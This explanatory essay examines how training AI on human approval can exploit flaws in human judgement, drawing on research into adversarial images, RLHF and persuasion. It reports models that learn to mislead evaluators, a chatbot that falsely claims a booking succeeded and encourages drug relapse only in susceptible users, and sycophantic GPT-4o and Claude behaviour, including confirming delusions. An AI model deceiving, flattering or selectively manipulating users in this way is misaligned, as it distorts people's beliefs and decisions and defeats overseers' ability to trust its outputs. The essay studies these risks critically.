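If rating errors follow a normal distribution, enormous errors are so rare that an option with a very high rating is usually both good and overrated. This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Human judgement may well be like this. We could be slightly wrong about most things and completely wrong about a few, such as an addictive drug or the doctrine of a cult.

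For example, suppose that in the case with equal spreads, one option in every thousand has a trick that raises its rating by 20, whatever the option is worth. A search of 100 options will usually miss the trick, and the winner's expected value is about 1.6. A search of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one option with the trick, which will easily win. The winner's expected value falls to about 1.0, so the person would have been better off with the shorter search.

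If errors have heavy tails and values do not, a longer search selects options with larger errors. The winner's rating keeps rising, but its expected value falls back towards that of an option picked at random. If values have equally heavy tails, so that a few options are extremely good, a longer search may keep finding better options. Nobody seems to know how errors in people's value judgements are distributed, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

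Goodhart's law loosely summarizes both effects. Human approval is the measure that stops being a good guide here, and companies also aim at it when they train AI models on users' ratings.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher then at Oxford, described an extreme version in a 2014 LessWrong post. He imagined people inspecting possible future worlds and choosing which one to make real. A siren world is one that a hostile designer has made irresistible to anyone who inspects it, while hiding something terrible. Armstrong added that a similar danger exists without a hostile designer, because a search for the worlds that people find most appealing may turn up what he called marketing worlds, which are optimised to look good. Their hidden features may be no better than those of a world picked at random, or worse if looking good uses up resources that could have made the world good.

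### Images that mislead people

The closest experiments to such a search use pictures, because it is usually clear what a picture shows. An image classifier is a neural network that calculates how probable each label is for a given picture. A computer can calculate how slightly changing each pixel would affect these probabilities, change all the pixels in the direction that favours a wrong label, and repeat. Changing one number has very little effect, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the effects add up.

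Nobody can do this calculation on a brain, so researchers have used networks to find altered images and then tested those images on people. The networks are now outdated, but the results about people are still informative.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) searched for images that would fool ten networks at once. They blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. In the pet sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on altered pictures than on unaltered ones.

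To check whether the alterations simply made the pictures harder to see, the experimenters also added them upside down. Of the 35 participants, 22 did worse with the original alteration than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "dog" and "cat" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered towards "dog". They chose the label favoured by the alteration more often than chance.

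People who had unlimited time generally gave the right label. Elsayed and colleagues offered two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections that these networks lacked, and those connections may make people harder to fool when they have time to look. Alternatively, people may be just as easy to fool, but with different images that researchers cannot find by searching such networks.

Other researchers disagreed about how similar people and networks are. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often tell how a machine would label an image designed to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, thought that people were making educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and the few answers they could choose from. When they controlled for such factors,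 people's agreement with the machine fell to near chance.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller alterations and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. In an experiment with 389 people, each version was altered towards a different label. People's choices depended on which label the question mentioned, so they were not just picking the clearer picture.

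The effect was reliable but small. When no colour value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people followed the alteration on 52 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network not used to make the images followed it on 85.3 percent. Even with alterations eight times as large, people made few mistakes when labelling a single picture.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by searching with networks that were hard to fool. These networks had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered images until it labels them correctly. The experimenters limited each change to a distance of 30, on a scale where two typical photographs are about 130 apart. Random changes of this size do not affect what people see, and changes found with an ordinary network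 had almost no effect either.

Each of 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the pictures had been altered using the hardened networks, about 90 percent of answers no longer named the original animal. When the alteration was aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

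It is less clear that these people were making a mistake. The hardened networks often add recognisable features of the new animal, and someone who says "bird" after a beak has been added may be right. Elsayed and colleagues had assumed that a person with unlimited time sees what is there. They acknowledged that an attempt to fool such a person would need a better standard of truth.

The experiments suggest that a search is more effective against people when it uses a better model of them. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two kinds of network and found that people responded more strongly to images from the kind that relied more on shape, as human vision does. Gaziv and colleagues had almost no success with an ordinary network but a great deal with a hardened one, whose responses were more human-like.

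### Steering simple choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for ways to influence what people do. In their first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, a computer program, the adversary, determined which squares would earn a reward. It was meant to make people prefer one of the squares, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

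The adversary would have needed far too many rounds to learn this by playing against people. The researchers therefore trained a network on the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game, and let the adversary practise against the network. They then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for the network. Most of what the adversary had learned therefore carried over to people.

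The adversary achieved this mainly by timing. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The adversary never gave false feedback, because people always received the reward assigned to the square they chose. They responded fairly sensibly to the rewards they saw, which the adversary controlled, so they did not necessarily value anything wrongly.

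Dezfouli and colleagues also steered people in a task about holding back a response and in a game about sharing money. In the game, they trained one version of the adversary to bring about a fair outcome, so the same technique can also serve good ends.

Later work applied the technique to people who make decisions with an AI's advice. One team modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter the explanations. This steered people towards decisions the team had chosen, and people often noticed nothing odd. *Position* (2025) argued that anyone testing such systems against attack must account for human factors, and introduced an attack based on timing.

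### From pictures to values

None of these experiments searched for mistakes in people's values. Whether the results extend to values depends partly on how thoroughly an experimenter can search for a person's mistakes. To learn how each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture affects someone's answer, an experimenter would have to ask at least one question per number, which would take about 42 hours at one answer a second. Gaziv and colleagues repeated the equivalent calculation up to 2,000 times for their largest alterations, which would take a person nine and a half years of continuous answering. More efficient methods would need fewer questions, but people's answers are also too coarse to reflect a tiny change in one pixel.

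This is less reassuring than it sounds, because all of these searches used a model in place of the person. The adversary in the squares game, for instance, was tried on people only after its training was over. A model is never a perfect copy, so some of the effect is lost when the results are tried on people. Alterations typically had to be about twice as large to work on people as on the hardened networks. But an AI with extensive records of what people have chosen, written and regretted could have a much better model than these researchers had, and it could test millions of options on that model before showing anyone the best one.

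People can also stop and think, or ask a friend. Suppose nine people with the same values rate each option in the arithmetic above, and their errors are independent and three times as spread out as the options' true value. Averaging the nine ratings cuts the spread of the errors to a third. The best of 1,000 options would then have an expected value of 2.3 instead of 1.0. If all nine make the same error, averaging does not reduce it. Some errors seem to be shared, since Veerabadran and colleagues found images that influenced separate groups of participants in the same direction.

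Extra time helps if the error comes from haste. It helped the people fooled by a glimpse of a picture, but subtler alterations still affected some people who had unlimited time. The woman choosing a house has months to think it over, and she can sell the house if she still gets it wrong. She would have no such remedy for a choice that changed what she wants, or one that nobody could undo.

Veerabadran and colleagues pointed out that a small shift in which of two pictures people choose, such as from 50 to 52 percent, could be reliable across a whole population, even though it would hardly matter to one person. They also noted that a computer can produce the images automatically on a very large scale. They did not know whether an alteration could affect something closer to a value, such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

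How much human error matters also depends on how hard the AI searches. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real-world use even though they misclassify some images that would not fool a person. He is discussing AI motives, but the same could be true of human judgement. Carlsmith also accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term values with extreme force, the result would be roughly worthless by human standards. Similarly, a person's approval may guide an AI well when it is choosing among ten holidays but very badly when the options are all possible futures.

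### Whether the errors fade as learners improve

In 2018, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether machine learning would overcome adversarial examples. Yudkowsky expected learned systems to keep having "squiggles", his term for inputs that look ordinary but produce wrong answers, and he expected a powerful intelligence to be able to find them. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would eliminate them. Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity and data to classify every altered image correctly than to classify most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

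A 2024 LessWrong essay took the work of Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that Christiano was right. If the changes that fool a hardened network also change what people see, the network's boundaries between categories must be in roughly the same places as people's. In the essay's similar example with handwritten digits, the attack had to delete part of a 9's loop to make a hardened network misread it, and the result looked like a 7 or a 4 to people as well.

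Dai doubted this in the comments. He thought adversarial training was treating symptoms and would be hard to apply to values. Its designers have to decide in advance what changes an attacker can make, and they need the right answer for every altered input. With pictures, they can assume that a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. A powerful AI could alter almost anything about the world, and nobody has a comparable rule for the value of the result. The designers could ask people instead, but this would be slow, and people's answers might contain the same kind of error.

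Another commenter replied that the problem was shrinking as networks grew, because larger ones rely more on shape and less on fine texture. Dai cited figures of 87 percent reliance on shape for one very large network and 96 percent for humans. He suspected that some of the improvement came from designers deliberately trying to close the gap. He also thought the slow progress was a bad sign, since the first very powerful AIs might not leave people another ten years to fix their values.

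The debate was mostly about errors in what machines learn, and people's own errors would remain even if Christiano is right. Suppose the AI that designs houses learns to predict the woman's ratings perfectly. It would no longer recommend houses she dislikes on sight, but it would still recommend houses she overrates. She would find these mistakes harder to notice, because she would agree with the AI every time. A better learner could also reduce the problem if it learned to predict what she would think after living in the house for a year, instead of what she thinks when she sees the drawings.

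## Training AI on human approval

In the house example, the AI searched for designs that one woman would rate highly. Developers run a similar search when they train a chatbot, but they do it before most users try the chatbot, and with ratings from many people. If those people tend to make the same mistake, the chatbot may learn to exploit it with everyone. The best-known method for training on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

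### From ratings to behaviour

The developer begins with a language model that has learned to continue text, and usually trains it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The scores have to predict the choices:

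chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 73 percent if A is one point ahead. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This happens many times, and nobody reads most of the answers.

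*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what the developer wants (such as a correct answer), what people approve of when they are short of time, and what the reward model scores highly. When people compare answers, they overlook subtle mistakes and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, long or flattering. The reward model learns these habits and may add errors of its own. Training the language model on the reward model's scores then amplifies all of these errors, because it favours whatever raises the score.

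Training can turn a small bias in people's judgments into a large bias in the model. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, people choose the more flattering one 60 percent of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score flattery about 0.41 points higher. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the language model strays from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the model gets the highest score after the penalty by multiplying its original odds of flattering someone by e^(0.41/β). A model that flattered people in 10 percent of its answers before training will then do so in 14 percent if β is 1, but in about 86 percent if β is 0.1.

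The raters in this example like flattery as much after the training as before, so the model has exploited a weakness they already had. A model could also get higher ratings by changing the people who give them, for instance by making a user more dependent on praise. Using more careful raters would reduce the exploitation, but it would help less when the model changes the rater, because the new ratings may accurately reflect what that person now wants.

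### More convincing but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF exploits weaknesses in real people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The team recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the outputs were correct, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each question and the students had ten. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

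For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
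|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' answers hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. In the second, the readers did worse than chance. Neither group had become lazy, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs.

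The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented more plausible evidence, picked out misleading fragments of the passage and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its errors were easier to see.

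The team also trained models on the correct answers instead of approval. These models did become more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. Nobody had designed the reward to encourage deception. The experiment doesn't show how well experts with unlimited time would have done.

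### Singling out susceptible users

People who rate answers for a company usually reveal little about themselves to the model, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many of them share. Users reveal much more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users.

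In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight with a tool that always failed. The user could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned an error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave better ratings afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This comes closer to changing the rater, although Williams and colleagues admitted that the set-up was unrealistic.

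Their most worrying result came from a therapy-like setting. They made 2 percent of users "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging something harmful, such as a return to drugs. The other 98 percent rewarded sensible advice. The chatbot learned to identify the gameable users from descriptions of their character, and encouraged harmful behavior only in them. It still did so when the descriptions no longer called those users gullible.

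A developer could easily miss this behaviour, because it would appear in only about two of every hundred random conversations, and standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) did not detect it. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the flight setting, this filtering stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in such weather.

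When Williams and colleagues had the trained chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They compared this to motivated reasoning, in which people find respectable grounds for what they already want to do. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in practice, because the experimenters invented the susceptible users. They argued that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful behaviour, which seems very likely.

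Both experiments date from 2024 and used models that were small even then. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest that Williams and colleagues tried had 27 billion. Developers have since changed their methods. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), training now often includes artificial examples based on a written description of good behaviour, although human feedback is still central. Better training targets have not removed the problem. The same study tested a newer reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the answer that carried more risk of distorting a user's beliefs or taking over their decisions.

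### When the AI changes the rater

Most alignment methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's cognitive state includes whatever affects how they evaluate things, such as their beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change this state so that the person would evaluate the same actions differently.

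Suppose an AI chooses three pieces of content to show a user, one after another. The user starts out calm, and rates calm content 6 and outrage 2. After seeing outrage once, the user is hooked for good, and rates outrage 10 and calm content 1.

| Who gives the ratings | Calm content three times | Outrage three times |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at the time of each showing | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 |
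| The calm self, judging all three | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| The hooked self, judging all three | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

An AI that maximises the ratings people give at the time will choose outrage. Outrage scores four points lower than the alternative on the first showing and four points higher on each of the next two. Both options would total 12 over two showings, but outrage has the higher total over any longer period. Carroll and colleagues proved more generally that an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to permanently move a person into a state where they give higher average ratings than they ever would have otherwise, if it can. They argue that recommender systems have this incentive when their developers train them to maximise clicks over time.

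Letting the calm self decide, since that is who the user was before the AI interfered, gives the right result here. But a user who was already hooked when the AI arrived would get outrage forever. If that user became calm again, the AI would try to get them hooked again, because it would still follow the earlier self's preferences. Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him even after he comes to hate it.

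The opposite choice is to ask people at the end, when they know how things turned out. This rewards the AI for changing people so that they approve of the result. A user hooked on outrage gives it a score of 30, whereas a user who has stayed calm gives calm content 18. Even with a single showing, outrage scores higher, by 10 to 6. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots is closest to this option, because people judge an answer after they have read it, when it may already have persuaded them.

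Carroll and colleagues considered five further options:

| What the AI aims at | What it shows in the example | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| The ratings of the selves the user would have had without the AI | Calm, if the user would have stayed calm | The AI cannot help people to outgrow what they would have become anyway, and may still change them for the worse |
| Ratings at the time, but without altering how the user develops | Calm | Good influence is forbidden too, so the AI may do almost nothing |
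| Only the next rating | Calm, because 6 beats 2 | The AI ignores later harm and is less capable |
| The ratings of one self that somebody has picked as the right one | It depends on who gets picked | Somebody has to make the choice, and serving that self may still turn the user into a different one |
| An outcome that every possible self finds at least as good as having no AI | Calm, if the user would see calm content anyway | Any one self can veto an improvement |

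The shorter horizon in the third row can also create bad incentives, so it may not be an easy way out. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the site less next month. An AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

The ratings alone don't justify siding with the calm self, although most people would. Suppose piano practice replaces outrage, and television replaces calm content. A beginner rates practice 2, then comes to love it, and from then on rates it 10 and television 1. The arithmetic is identical, but now the later self seems to know better. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, and conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right self from the mathematics alone.

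The difference presumably lies in how the change came about and whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Their model has no direct way to represent this, since each self rates what the AI does and never the change from one self to another. This leaves out wishes such as "I don't want to become someone who enjoys this". Adding such wishes would help with outrage, because the calm user could object in advance. It would help less with piano practice, because a beginner may object to becoming someone who practises every day and later be very glad of the change.

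### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

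OpenAI also relied on approval when it tested the update. It tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The explanation fits the experiments well, but OpenAI described it as an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the cause. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. The episode therefore supports the claim that approval can hide a problem from a developer more strongly than the claim that thumbs-up ratings alone created the problem. It also provides little evidence about lasting changes in users, because the update was available for only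 a few days.

### How agreement affects a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models and then tested its effect on people. When users asked for advice, the models approved of their actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. In each of these posts, other members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

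In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply from an AI. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to a sycophantic AI or one that did not simply take their side. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

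| Effect of a sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects did not depend much on personality or attitudes to AI, so they do not seem limited to especially gullible people. One possible reason is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person in the dispute less often and said less about how that person might see it.

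Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the sycophantic replies caused the difference. We can be less sure that they made people's judgement worse. The experimenters asked for ambiguous conflicts in the second study, and nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been in the right. The comparison was also between two AIs, so it does not tell us how people would have felt after talking to a friend or to nobody. And the participants reported only what they intended to do, immediately after the conversation.

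Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to the AI that made them less willing to apologise. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would get more of the same behaviour. The researchers did not train any models to show this, but experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues suggest how it could happen.

### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for harm in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. Relying on an AI is not in itself disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use satellite navigation can still see the world accurately and act on what they care about.

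The team used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them. Since a conversation rarely reveals someone's deeper values, they mainly measured the potential for harm. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

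About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development. In some conversations, Claude declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote dozens of romantic messages that the user seemed to send unchanged. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and rarely objected to them.

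The team also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions that people regretted in 0.018 percent. Some users who had sent a message Claude drafted came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The team detected no case in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method relied on the user noticing the problem and mentioning it in the same conversation.

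These figures depend on how well Claude judges conversations with Claude. The team compared its ratings with human ratings, and over 95 percent were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test because the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A judge who rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

The study cannot show that Claude caused the beliefs or the dependence. Someone with a delusion may seek out a chatbot that agrees with it, and someone in a crisis may both rely on Claude and make decisions they regret. The most vulnerable users did have higher rates of apparent harm, which fits either explanation. Sharma and colleagues also found that, between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common in conversations that users had rated. They could not say why, since the kind of people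 who left ratings may have changed.

Among those rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. People may misjudge what is good for them, though Sharma and colleagues add that many may simply want to defer to someone else. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments, but the rated conversations have the advantage of coming from people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes.

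### Asking users later

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when users liked the model. This directly addresses its mistake in April. Its two posts include no measurements of whether the changes worked.

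OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with harms that people come to recognise, such as sending a former partner a message they regret the next morning. It is less likely to help when the AI has changed the person giving the rating. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues identified as having taken on false beliefs expressed no regret, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. If a developer asked them a month later, many might still say they were satisfied, as the hooked user would. To detect the change, the developer would need to know what they had thought beforehand, and would then have to decide whether to believe their earlier or later answer.

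## Deliberate manipulation and defence against it

Dai's second problem concerns people who deliberately try to change other people's values with the help of AI. OpenAI, by contrast, did not intend to make ChatGPT's users more impulsive.

Suppose two rival movements each have such an AI. A movement that manipulates the other's members gains 3 units of whatever it cares about, and its rival loses 5. Each movement is 3 units better off manipulating whatever its rival does, so both do it, and each ends up 2 units worse off than if neither had. The owners need not be malicious. Dai admitted that he might accept manipulating people whose values were very likely wrong, such as those who only want to maximise the glory of their god, especially if they were trying to do the same to him.

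He expected this contest to favour attackers over defenders, and people with simple values over people who are morally uncertain.

### What each side has to measure

The owner of an AI that is trying to manipulate someone can check whether it is succeeding by asking the target whether they now accept the desired value, or by watching whether they have started to act in the owner's interest. The AI can then use this feedback to keep the approaches that work and drop the rest, much as a program learns to play a game from its score.

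In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind. They had recorded how people's political opinions changed in 56,283 conversations with AI, and they trained a reward model to predict the change from the conversation so far. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 percentage points to about 9. It added much less to the leading commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had compared this method to hiring a team of speechwriters and picking the speech most likely to sway the audience.

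An AI that defends someone against manipulation has no such score. If it resisted every attempt to change her mind, it would block a friend who points out that she has been unfair to her sister. It has to allow the changes she would endorse on careful reflection and stop the others. But her reflection may take years, and a successful manipulation may distort it. Developers therefore have few reliably labelled examples for training the defender.

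The developer could try to write down a definition of manipulation instead. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to give up meat, and an AI that works for a meat company writes to her. It tells her, truthfully, that many people who give up meat go back to it, that some become short of iron, and that harvesting crops kills field mice. It mentions nothing on the other side. She checks each statement, finds that it is true, and decides to go on eating meat. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and three common proposals treat this message differently:

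| Manipulation is influence that ... | Does the message count? | What a filter would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| gets round a person's judgement instead of informing it | Probably not, since she weighed reasons and each was true | How she reached her decision |
| tries to make someone believe or want something that the sender thinks is a mistake | Yes, if the company thinks the full evidence favours giving up meat; no, if it believes its own case | What the sender really thinks |
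| would stop working if the person understood how it worked | Yes, if she would discount the facts on learning that the AI had picked them for their effect on her; no, if she expected a sales pitch | How she would react to an explanation |

The message contains none of this information. An animal charity that sent her only true stories about slaughterhouses would raise the same questions. A filter that blocked every one-sided appeal would avoid these questions, but it would also block most campaigns, including some that improved people's morals. For example, opponents of the slave trade circulated a drawing of captives packed into a ship. It was one-sided and upsetting, and it showed people something they needed to know.

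### Who can afford to stop listening

Someone who is certain that only the glory of their god matters sees no need for further moral development. They can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values, and the AI does not have to decide which of these messages are manipulative. A person who is unsure what matters needs other people's arguments and experiences to work it out. Their AI therefore has to let some influence through, and an attacker can imitate the kind it lets through.

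Dai thought that simple values would also help in attack. One likely reason is that they are easier to state and test for. An AI can check whether someone has joined a religion much more easily than whether they have become wiser about ethics. People with moral doubts may also hesitate to change anyone else. If only people with such doubts can be converted, simple values will tend to spread whether or not they are right.

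Blocking has drawbacks even for people who are certain of their values. A message that threatens those values may also contain news they need, such as a warning about a disease. Dai thought that people who do not care whether their values are corrupted are probably making a mistake, and that an AI that helped them correct it would benefit everyone. But an AI told to block anything that might change its user's values would presumably block that help too.

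### How persuasive AI has become

The reward model was only part of the 2025 research, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence. This changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with an increase of about 1.6 points. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given concerns about personalised propaganda.

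The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

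These experiments did not show how AI compares with a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 listeners, who did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are in percentage points, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

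| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions | How much further AI moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
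| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

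In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

Such effects have varied in how long they last. In the 2025 research, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team followed up with its listeners after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

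One conversation with an AI therefore changes opinions considerably at first but only slightly in the long term. An attacker could talk to the same person every week, but nobody seems to know whether the effects would build up. The listeners were also paid to take part, and the human persuaders were strangers, so a friend might do better than the debaters did.

### Whether truth has an advantage

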